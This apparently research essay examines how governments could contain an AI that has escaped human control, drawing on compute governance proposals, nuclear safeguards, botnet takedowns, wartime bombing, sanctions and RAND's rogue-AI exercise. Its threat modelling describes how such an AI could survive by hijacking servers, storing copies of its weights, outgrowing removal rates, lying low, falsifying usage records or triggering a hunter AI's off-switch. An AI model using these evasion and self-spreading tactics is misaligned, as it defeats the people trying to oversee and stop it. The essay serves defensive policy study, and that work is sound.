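*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop large training runs everywhere. The button would combine limits built into chips, tracking of chips and users, and legal controls on production and export. An international body, perhaps modeled on the nuclear inspectorate, would collect declarations and send inspectors.

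Most of these measures target training, but two of them could also help after an escape:

- **Offline licensing**, in which chips need regular renewals to keep running, would let the licensing body cut off a chip that someone had moved to a prohibited country. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version for existing chips could be ready within a year through a firmware update, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low.
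- **Model locking** encrypts a model's weights during training so that only approved chips can run them. If it worked, a copy of the weights would be useless in a country without controls, whatever that country's government did. It needs another one to five years of research, and it wouldn't stop an AI that was still running on its developer's approved chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues don't claim that governments are ready to agree to any of this.

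### Cutting off supplies

Countries that refuse to join could lose access to new chips. The United States already threatens similar penalties. Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

Cutting off chip deliveries to a country would work slowly, because the country would keep the chips it has and a rogue AI there could run as many copies as before. Threatening a cutoff would be more useful before an emergency, when the government still has future deliveries to lose.

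The Washington think tank CSIS warned that the Diffusion Rule could drive countries toward Chinese technology. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* named Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute. The danger looks limited for chips for now, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The warning is more convincing for software, because China already makes the best open-weight models and anyone can download them.

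### Verification between rivals

Rival states would accept limits more readily if each could check that the other was complying. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

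With several layers, neither side has to trust any single device. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, a violation would get past all six less than 2% of the time. But a state that set out to cheat would try to defeat several layers at once, and engineers haven't yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

The plan covers AI development and deployment that uses thousands of advanced chips. It could show that a rival wasn't secretly giving a rogue AI a large data center, but a state that complied fully could still have copies of the AI running on small servers that nobody had checked.

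Many governments would object to foreign inspectors or foreign-controlled chips on their territory, especially in military data centers. They might also doubt the motives of whoever runs the system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), listed promoting American technology worldwide among the country's aims, alongside national security. The exemption for American buyers in Malaysia and Brazil gives local companies another reason to see the controls as a way to give American firms a commercial advantage. Baker and colleagues call for safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. Shared control would reduce that risk, but it could let one state block action in an emergency.

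### RAND's exercise on a rogue AI attack

In 2025 RAND tested how American officials might respond to rogue AI agents operating in many countries at once. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

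Each exercise had two stages. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar attacks occurred around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

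The participants' choices in the first stage depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

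The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so participants wanted a fast way to identify the attacker. They also settled on steps that made sense in every case: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants in every exercise wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also doubted that the government could carry out a coordinated shutdown, since it didn't know which systems were most at risk and would need the help of the companies that made and ran them. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI to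 be in place before any crisis.

Nobody played China or any other foreign government, so the exercises show what Americans would want to know before cooperating, but not what would persuade other states to join them. The scenario also revealed the attacker's identity after a week. A real investigation could take longer or reach the wrong answer, especially if the AI attacked through hijacked servers in a rival country. Even OpenAI, which had records of what its own models had done, needed four days to link them to the breach Hugging Face had announced. Governments would have to gather such records from companies in several countries, some of which might suspect that the United States had launched the attack.

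## How far compute resembles fissile material

Governments that wanted to jointly control chips would have a precedent. For more than half a century, international inspectors have tracked uranium and plutonium that could be used in bombs, including in countries that distrust each other. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that, of at least fifty comparisons for AI, the one with nuclear weapons seems to have prevailed.

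### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Fissile material consists of atoms that split when slow neutrons hit them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. The two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a bomb maker has to raise that share through a difficult process called enrichment.

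In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the strongest case for the comparison. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium." Both are physical goods that few organizations can make, so governments can count and guard them. The amount also matters in both cases. More fissile material allows a bigger explosion, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark scores.

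Their proposal, which they call compute security, has four main parts:

- Sellers would need a license that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Trusted companies could be exempt if they reported every resale or move.
- Officers would visit data centers to compare the chips with the declared inventory. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips were still there.
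- Inspectors would verify the disposal of broken or obsolete chips, so that nobody could quietly resell them.
- Updates to firmware, the software closest to the hardware, would make chips report their location, require regular authorization and connect only to approved chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the firmware to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can get, but not to provide perfect security. They designed compute security mainly against terrorists and small hostile states. They rely more on isolation and monitoring to guard against AI systems that escape human control.

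Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to see a common interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material because neither country wanted anyone else to get it. They think the United States could urge China to guard its chips for the same reason.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its basic method is material accounting:

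- Expected stock = opening stock + material received or produced − material shipped or used

Inspectors compare this figure with what they find when they count containers, weigh material and take samples. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has disturbed the material since the last visit.

The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the values as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not the minimum a bomb needs. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits.

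Accounting for nuclear material is harder at large plants. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1%, the error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals help compensate for such errors.

### Seven properties compared

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 6 to 59 makers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment | One company at some steps |
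| Civilian use | Mainly electricity | Nearly every industry |
| Detectability | Gives off radiation | No radiation; satellites can spot large sites |
| Remote use | Impossible | Normal |
| Copying the finished product | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy the file |
| Lifespan | Thousands of years or more | Perhaps five years in service |
| Dangerous amount | Nearly constant | Shrinks every year |

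Chips have fewer producers than nuclear goods, which makes them easier to control. Sastry and colleagues took the range of 6 to 59 producers from a study of goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries. Critics reply that the chip makers' dominance is temporary. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, whereas nobody can invent a substitute for plutonium or enriched uranium. Ansari also thinks the opportunity to control chips is shrinking, but it hasn't disappeared, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

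The critics have better evidence on smuggling. By the end of 2025, smugglers had moved an estimated 3% of the world's AI compute to China. Few people would call nuclear safeguards a success if 3% of the world's plutonium had gone missing.

Chips are harder to control than fissile material because their civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a country can run nuclear power plants without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. Other governments can therefore supply it with fuel on condition that it does neither. AI has no such dividing line, because a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a computation leaves no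 physical trace in a data center to show whether it was allowed.

Radiation detectors at ports can't find chips, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers later.

Before an AI escapes, the largest difference between compute and fissile material may be that model weights can be copied. Sastry and colleagues observe that knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs fissile material. Someone who has a model's weights, however, can skip training. A rogue AI that has its own weights is closer to a finished bomb than to a blueprint, though unlike a bomb, it can copy itself.

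Chips wear out, which should make compute easier to limit, but gains in training efficiency could outweigh the loss. Plutonium from the 1940s is still usable, whereas the world's stock of AI chips would decline within years if factories stopped making them. Suppose half the chips failed in three years while training became six times as efficient each year. The remaining half could then train about 100 times as many models of a given capability as the whole stock could at the start.

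### A dangerous amount that keeps shrinking

Physics determines how much plutonium a chain reaction needs, but people disagree about how much should worry inspectors. According to Moore, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms instead of the IAEA's 8 because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium value to 1 kilogram. These disagreements are about the bomb's design and its builder's skill. Whichever value is right, it will be almost the same next year, and the IAEA has kept its own values since 1980.

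A similar figure for compute might be the number of chips that could train a dangerous model within a year. Suppose the model takes 10^26 FLOP today. At a third of peak speed, that would require about 4,800 H100s. The table shows how the number would fall at three estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient:

| Time from now | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
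| Today | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| 1 year | 1,600 | 800 | 240 |
| 2 years | 530 | 130 | 12 |
| 3 years | 180 | 22 | 1 |
| 4 years | 59 | 4 | 1 |

The lowest numbers are the least certain, because nobody knows whether such fast gains can continue that long. The table also leaves out experiments, and a rogue AI would have to learn or discover the new methods. Still, at the sixfold rate, a 1,000-chip limit that looked strict today would be too loose within a year. If plutonium behaved the same way, the significant quantity would fall from 8 kilograms to 1.3 kilograms after one year, 220 grams after two and 37 grams after three.

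Inspections would have to become more frequent. Moore estimates that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often. By that rule, a data center that was inspected once a year would need a visit every two months after one year of sixfold gains, every ten days after two years and more than once every two days after three. Changing the nuclear values even once is politically difficult, partly because the IAEA is short of money, and a compute agency would face the same dispute every year.

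MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let members change the compute thresholds as training methods improve. It would also slow that improvement by banning research into such methods. Nuclear treaties don't need to ban physics research to keep the significant quantity stable.

How long the treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would work depends heavily on the research ban. With sixfold gains a year, 16 H100s could train the 10^26 model in a year-long run after a little more than three years. With threefold gains, that would take about five years. If the ban slowed gains to 1.6-fold a year, the lowest estimate of recent progress, it would take about 12 years.

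These figures apply to training. The dangerous amount of compute is more stable for a rogue AI that only has to keep running. But for a model the size of Kimi K3, that amount is about 20 H100s, which is probably too small for any worldwide inspection system to guard.

AI Frontiers objects that a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually as its performance improves. This difference weakens the comparison but makes imperfect controls on chips more worthwhile. Just 1% of the world's plutonium could make many bombs. A rogue AI with 1% of the world's chips could do serious harm, but its opponents could still have far more compute.

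### Chips that never leave the building

Nuclear inspectors look mainly for governments or thieves that take material from where it belongs. A rogue AI may already be running on legally owned chips that never move, so inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing.

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose something close to this for AI companies in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database of all its chip-hours, recording, for example, who ran each job, which model it used and what data it processed. The purpose is to verify that companies have moved compute away from research that makes AI more capable, not to find a rogue AI. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to hide their work.

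A 6% error might be acceptable for checking a company's overall priorities. But at OpenAI's estimated size at the end of 2025, it would equal about 104,000 H100s, enough to run 1.6 million digital workers by Epoch AI's central estimate. In nuclear terms, thousands of significant quantities could be missing while the accounts still looked acceptable. Unlike plutonium, an AI with access to a company's software might also falsify its own records.

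### What nonproliferation achieved

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Coverage was partial in some of the most important states. The agency checked only particular items and facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected sites in the five officially recognized nuclear powers.

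Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Sastry and colleagues say there have been no cases of nuclear terrorism. They partly credit the nuclear control system for this record. The system has also failed at times. North Korea built up its nuclear program partly through illegal supply networks. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned how much of Iraq's weapons program they had missed while checking its declared sites. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) says the war's aftermath highlighted the limits of safeguards.

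Restraint may have done more than inspections to keep the number of nuclear powers small. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks of building a bomb and decided against it, while a country willing to accept the drawbacks would probably have succeeded in time. A rogue AI that wanted more chips would have no comparable reason for restraint. Restraint by governments and companies could still help if they decided that sheltering such a system was too dangerous.

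Political agreement on nuclear controls also took a long time. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bombs. With sixfold yearly gains, a compute limit would be out of date long before 23 years had passed.

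Hatz defends the comparison anyway, because learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also useful. AI Frontiers suggests starting instead with bodies that set standards for aviation or telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero favor agreements on behavior, such as the US-Soviet agreement to avoid dangerous maneuvers at sea. Such rules might make companies and governments more careful, but a rogue AI wouldn't have to follow them.

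Ansari borrows a more modest standard from the IAEA, which allows chips to be vulnerable to tampering as long as inspectors can detect it. That works against a government that fears exposure and needs time to turn diverted material into a bomb. But a rogue AI could copy itself to another country within hours, so inspectors could easily find evidence of misuse too late. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls for technology that monitors computations as they happen and, ideally, blocks forbidden ones.

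## What happens when an adaptable opponent is denied resources

A rogue AI could survive even if inspectors and police kept finding its machines, because it could keep acquiring new ones. Its total hardware would shrink only if people removed machines faster than it added them. Armies, governments and police have tried many times to deny resources to determined opponents, with very mixed results.

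### Growth against removal

Let *g* be the share by which the AI would increase its hardware each day if nobody interfered, and *d* the share that defenders remove each day:

- Hardware tomorrow = hardware today × (1 + *g* − *d*)

The AI's hardware shrinks only if defenders remove it faster than the AI adds more. An AI that doubles its hardware every week grows by 10.4% a day, so defenders have to remove more than about 10% every day. If they remove 5%, the AI still doubles its hardware every 13 days. If they remove 15%, its hardware halves about every 15 days. Even then, an AI that started with 1,000 chips would take more than three months to shrink to a single eight-chip server.

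Removing 10% of the machines a day means that the average machine lasts about 10 days. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. An AI that would otherwise double its hijacked machines every week would still double them about every three weeks if it lost half of them every 10 days. Slower growth is much easier to stop. An AI that would otherwise expand its rented fleet by half every month would stop growing if it lost 1.4% of the fleet a day.

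A single large raid only sets the AI back:

- Delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share of hardware left)

If a raid left one sixteenth of the hardware, an AI that doubled weekly would recover in four weeks.

Real growth wouldn't be this smooth. The AI would run out of easy targets, and both sides would learn from each other's moves.

### Botnets that came back

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control, usually through central servers. Botnets are the closest precedent for a rogue AI running on stolen machines, because their operators can copy their software and rebuild within days.

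In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners set out to disrupt TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that they disabled 62 of the 69 core servers they identified. The other seven were hijacked devices such as routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their owners. In roughly a week, the operators tried to add 59 more servers. Microsoft and its partners disabled all but one of them, sometimes within three hours of finding them. By October 18, 8 of the 128 known servers remained.

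TrickBot survived anyway. Its operators kept a few servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan, according to Duo's *Microsoft continues dismantling Trickbot*. By late 2021, the security company Check Point had counted more than 140,000 new victims, Dark Reading reported. Check Point researchers Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues found that the operators were still adding features five years after TrickBot first appeared. But Microsoft had mainly wanted to keep the operators busy until the US election on November 3, 2020, and it reported that they were spending their time rebuilding instead of launching new attacks.

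The campaign against Emotet, another botnet, went further. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). In April they uninstalled Emotet from every infected computer they could reach around the world. But its operators still had their software and their criminal partners. Emotet returned in November because TrickBot began installing it on computers that TrickBot already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

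Ten months is a long delay for such an operation. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied services that charge a fee to flood a victim's website or home connection with traffic. In December 2022, police seized the websites of the 48 largest. More than half of the sites came back, typically within a day. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little effect.

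But the returning sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators quit. Police had set up fake services, warned customers and made arrests, so both customers and operators felt less safe. Similar tactics might scare off people a rogue AI had hired, but wouldn't affect an AI that needed no one's help.

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites research on spam that also found little effect six weeks after most botnet takedowns. Takedowns that included seizures worked best in the long run. Ife and colleagues tracked three botnets for a year and found that the operators moved elsewhere or carried on in defiance. A minority of the malicious files accounted for most of the downloads, so defenders could achieve the most by focusing on those files. Against the AI worm that Guan and colleagues tested, the best targets would be the few infected machines with chips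 good enough to run the model, because all the others depend on them.

### Bombing ball bearings and oil

Factories are harder to replace than servers, but Germany replaced much of its ball-bearing production during the Second World War. American planners expected a shortage of bearings to cause a wholesale industrial collapse, according to the National WWII Museum's *Schweinfurt–Regensburg Raid*. About half of Germany's bearings came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. Bombers hit the plants on August 17, 1943. Production there fell to 35% of its earlier level in September, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), which drew on captured German records.

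The Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers in the second raid, in October, and did not return for four months. Germany used that time to spread production across more sites and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearings. It also had large stocks of bearings, and its machine tools had survived better than the buildings around them. By the autumn of 1944, bearing production was back to its earlier level. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

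The Allies also worried that neutral Sweden would make up for Germany's losses. A 1944 telegram published by the U.S. Department of State discusses threatening to blacklist Swedish suppliers that met German needs created by the air raids.

Attacks on synthetic oil did much more damage. Germany had little fuel in reserve, and its synthetic oil plants were too large and complex to split up easily. The Allies also bombed the plants repeatedly. They first attacked Leuna, the largest, in May 1944, and several thousand workers had it partly running again in about ten days. It reached 75% of capacity in early July, before the next raid shut it down. The Allies attacked it 22 times, and over the rest of the war it averaged 9% of capacity. The synthetic plants' total production fell from 310,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September. The following winter, 1,200 German tanks massed against the Soviet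 army ran out of fuel.

The Allies needed 18,328 tons of bombs to suppress production at Leuna, about one and a half times what they dropped on the entire ball-bearing industry. The effort was worthwhile partly because Germany had no substitute for fuel. Its air force accepted more than twice as many aircraft in 1944 as in 1942, despite heavy raids on the factories, but lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use them well.

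A large training cluster is hard to disperse, like the Leuna synthetic fuel plant, because it needs a lot of power, cooling and fast links in one place. Small servers that each run copies of an AI are more like Germany's dispersed ball-bearing workshops. Repeated attacks would therefore be better at preventing a rogue AI from training a large successor than at eliminating its existing copies.

### Blockades and sanctions

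The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War had been in place for more than four years when Germany stopped fighting. German chemists replaced imported nitrate, which was needed for explosives and fertilizer, with compounds made using nitrogen from the air. Neutral neighbors resold food and materials to Germany until the Allies restricted what those countries could import. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) counts the blockade as at least a partial success, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the armies.

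They examined 174 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several goals or targets, which brought the total to 204:

| Goal | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Changing a government or making it more democratic | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
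| Weakening a country's military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Hufbauer and colleagues counted sanctions as a success if they made a modest contribution to a goal that the country imposing them at least partly achieved. Even by this fairly low standard, sanctions succeeded only 19% of the time when the two sides were already hostile, and military force or the threat of it played a part in seven of the nine successes.

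Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed an earlier edition that claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five, or 4% of all the cases. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to direct or indirect force, found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concessions, judged that six weren't economic sanctions, and considered the outcome of three unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, a coauthor of the original study, responded, and the argument continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

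Part of this dispute doesn't matter for a rogue AI. Pape defines economic sanctions as an attempt to change a government's behavior by making its country poorer. Denying chips to an AI would be closer to what he calls a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to limit what an opponent can do. An embargo can work even if the opponent never gives in, so the most relevant figure is the 31% success rate for weakening a country's military. That figure includes campaigns that accompanied wars.

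His explanation of why sanctions fail still applies. Modern states can usually find substitutes for what they lose, and their leaders can shift the hardship onto other people. Disagreements among the countries imposing the sanctions also help the target. In the 1990s, the United States exempted European companies from penalties for investing in Iranian oil and gas, so Iran could still get Western money and technology.

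### Chip controls and Chinese efficiency

American restrictions on chip exports to China are a strategic embargo on compute, and Chinese developers have responded partly by using their chips more efficiently. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower links between chips to comply with the original 2022 rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and wrote software that let the chips calculate while they exchanged data, which made up for some of the lost speed.

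Scarcity gave DeepSeek an extra reason to be efficient, but it is unclear how much of V3's roughly tenfold saving over Llama 3 came from scarcity. Developers with plenty of chips economize too, as Anthropic did in training most of its 2026 Claude models. The controls also hurt DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

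A rogue AI with few chips could use them more efficiently by copying the methods DeepSeek published. Greater efficiency can make up for a slow loss of chips, but even a sixfold gain per year is only about 0.5% per day. If the contest lasts a few weeks and the AI is trying to double its hardware every week, the number of machines defenders remove matters far more than efficiency gains.

### Substitutes, stockpiles, speed and leaks

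The same four factors would affect attempts to deny hardware to a rogue AI:

| Factor | Effect in earlier campaigns | Equivalent for a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Germany could use other bearings but had no replacement for fuel | Smaller or compressed models that run on weaker chips |
| Stockpiles | Stocks of bearings covered the months of repair | Money, spare cloud accounts and stored copies of its weights |
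| Speed | Microsoft disabled some new servers within three hours | The time people take to find its machines |
| Leaks | TrickBot kept servers in four countries and helped revive Emotet | Careless providers, safe havens and human helpers |

Stockpiles may give a rogue AI its largest advantage, because a stored copy of its weights is never used up, whereas Germany used up its fuel reserves in about six months.

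The AI could run a weaker model on gaming cards, but otherwise it would have more trouble finding a substitute for chips. Defenders would therefore gain more by repeatedly cutting off machines that can hold the full model than by tracking down every copy of the model file.

### RAND's emergency options

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened large numbers of people, governments might consider far more drastic measures. Some participants in the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran for RAND suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, one of the exercise's organizers, later examined that idea and two others in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper covers only measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

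A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces a brief, intense electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and antennas. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse could put 500 volts into an antenna one centimeter long, enough to destroy small components.

However, buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, and large data centers may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

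The electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might do more damage to power grids than to the AI's chips. People would then lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight any surviving copies. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

**Internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks constantly tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. If all the largest network companies withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.
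- **Disabling the domain name system,** which converts names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day. An AI could also save the numerical addresses and use them directly.
- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** There are more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private cables and satellites would still carry some of it.

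Any of these methods would disrupt banking, public safety and industry, and would still leave the AI on machines it already controlled. In the growth model, a shutdown lowers *g* because the AI has more trouble reaching new machines. But it also lowers *d*, because investigators, cloud providers and governments would have to find and shut down copies without using the internet.

**AI tools.** Vermeer describes two kinds of software that would spread from machine to machine. "Digital vermin" would fill computers with useless calculations to leave less capacity for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Digital vermin would lower *g*, and hunter/killer AI would raise *d*.

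The hunter's one clear advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has built them. Giving the hunter enough freedom to win might also make it hard to control. A built-in off-switch would help people stop it afterward, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

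Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, even when combined. The paper recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand, so that governments could respond with many coordinated local measures.

### Cutting power or cloud access selectively

Local measures would do far less damage if people knew where the AI was running. Vermeer leaves them out of the main comparison but says cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better than a pulse when authorities can identify specific targets.

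| Measure | What people must know or control | Effect on the AI | Main damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend cloud accounts | Which accounts are suspicious | Stops those copies within minutes | Some honest customers lose service |
| Shut down a data center | The site, including its backup generators | Stops every copy there | All its customers lose service |
| Cut power to a region | The general area | Stops copies at sites without backup power | Homes, hospitals and businesses lose electricity |
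| Shut down the internet | Network operators in many countries | Slows its spread | Communications fail worldwide |
| Use electromagnetic pulses | Dozens to hundreds of nuclear warheads | Uncertain | Ruined power grids and possible nuclear war |

A regional power cut might not stop the AI, because large data centers have backup generators that could keep its chips running while nearby homes went dark. Asking the data center's owner to switch off the machines running the AI would be safer and more effective, unless the owner was protecting it.

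Five American companies own 71% of the world's compute, so cloud suspensions would reach a large share of it. In an emergency, these companies could suspend every recently opened account that rented AI chips and restore each one after checking the customer. This would catch some unidentified copies of the AI. It would miss copies on older hijacked accounts, and the 29% of compute owned by others would still amount to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

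Timing matters as much as coverage. If providers closed suspicious accounts one at a time, the first closure would warn the AI to move. If they shut down 90% of its machines at once, an AI that doubled its machines weekly would need more than three weeks to recover, and investigators could use that time to look for the rest. The TrickBot campaign suggests that providers would also have to keep shutting down new machines after that.

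### Opponents that weren't machines

All these earlier opponents were human organizations, roughly as capable as the people trying to stop them, so the comparison could either overstate or understate how well denying resources would work against a rogue AI.

A rogue AI could react much faster than human organizations. The German bearing industry took about a year to recover, and Emotet took ten months. In Air and colleagues' experiment, a small model spread to three other countries in less than three hours. Human organizations also depend on people who can be frightened, bribed or arrested. Police arrested an operator of Dridex, a botnet that Ife and colleagues studied, but an AI with a hundred independent copies has no such operator to arrest.

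On the other hand, a newly escaped AI would be much weaker than wartime Germany. It would have no territory, factories or army, and it would have to hide from the owners of most of its machines. Defenders could also use their own AI, running on far more hardware. METR's findings from early 2026 suggest that a rogue AI of that period might have made mistakes that experienced criminals would avoid, because agents were still poor at stealth and strategic judgment. Models have improved since then.

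An AI might also choose not to grow. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which an AI escapes because it sees too great a risk that a successor it designed would not share its goals. Such an AI could keep a few copies on ordinary servers and wait. The growth model would then be a poor guide, because defenders could remove 99% of the AI's hardware and still leave it able to run.

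The greatest uncertainty is what would happen if the AI were much more capable than its pursuers. It might find substitutes that no human engineer had thought of, or persuade a government to protect it. No blockade, bombing campaign or botnet takedown has tested how well denial works against an opponent like that.
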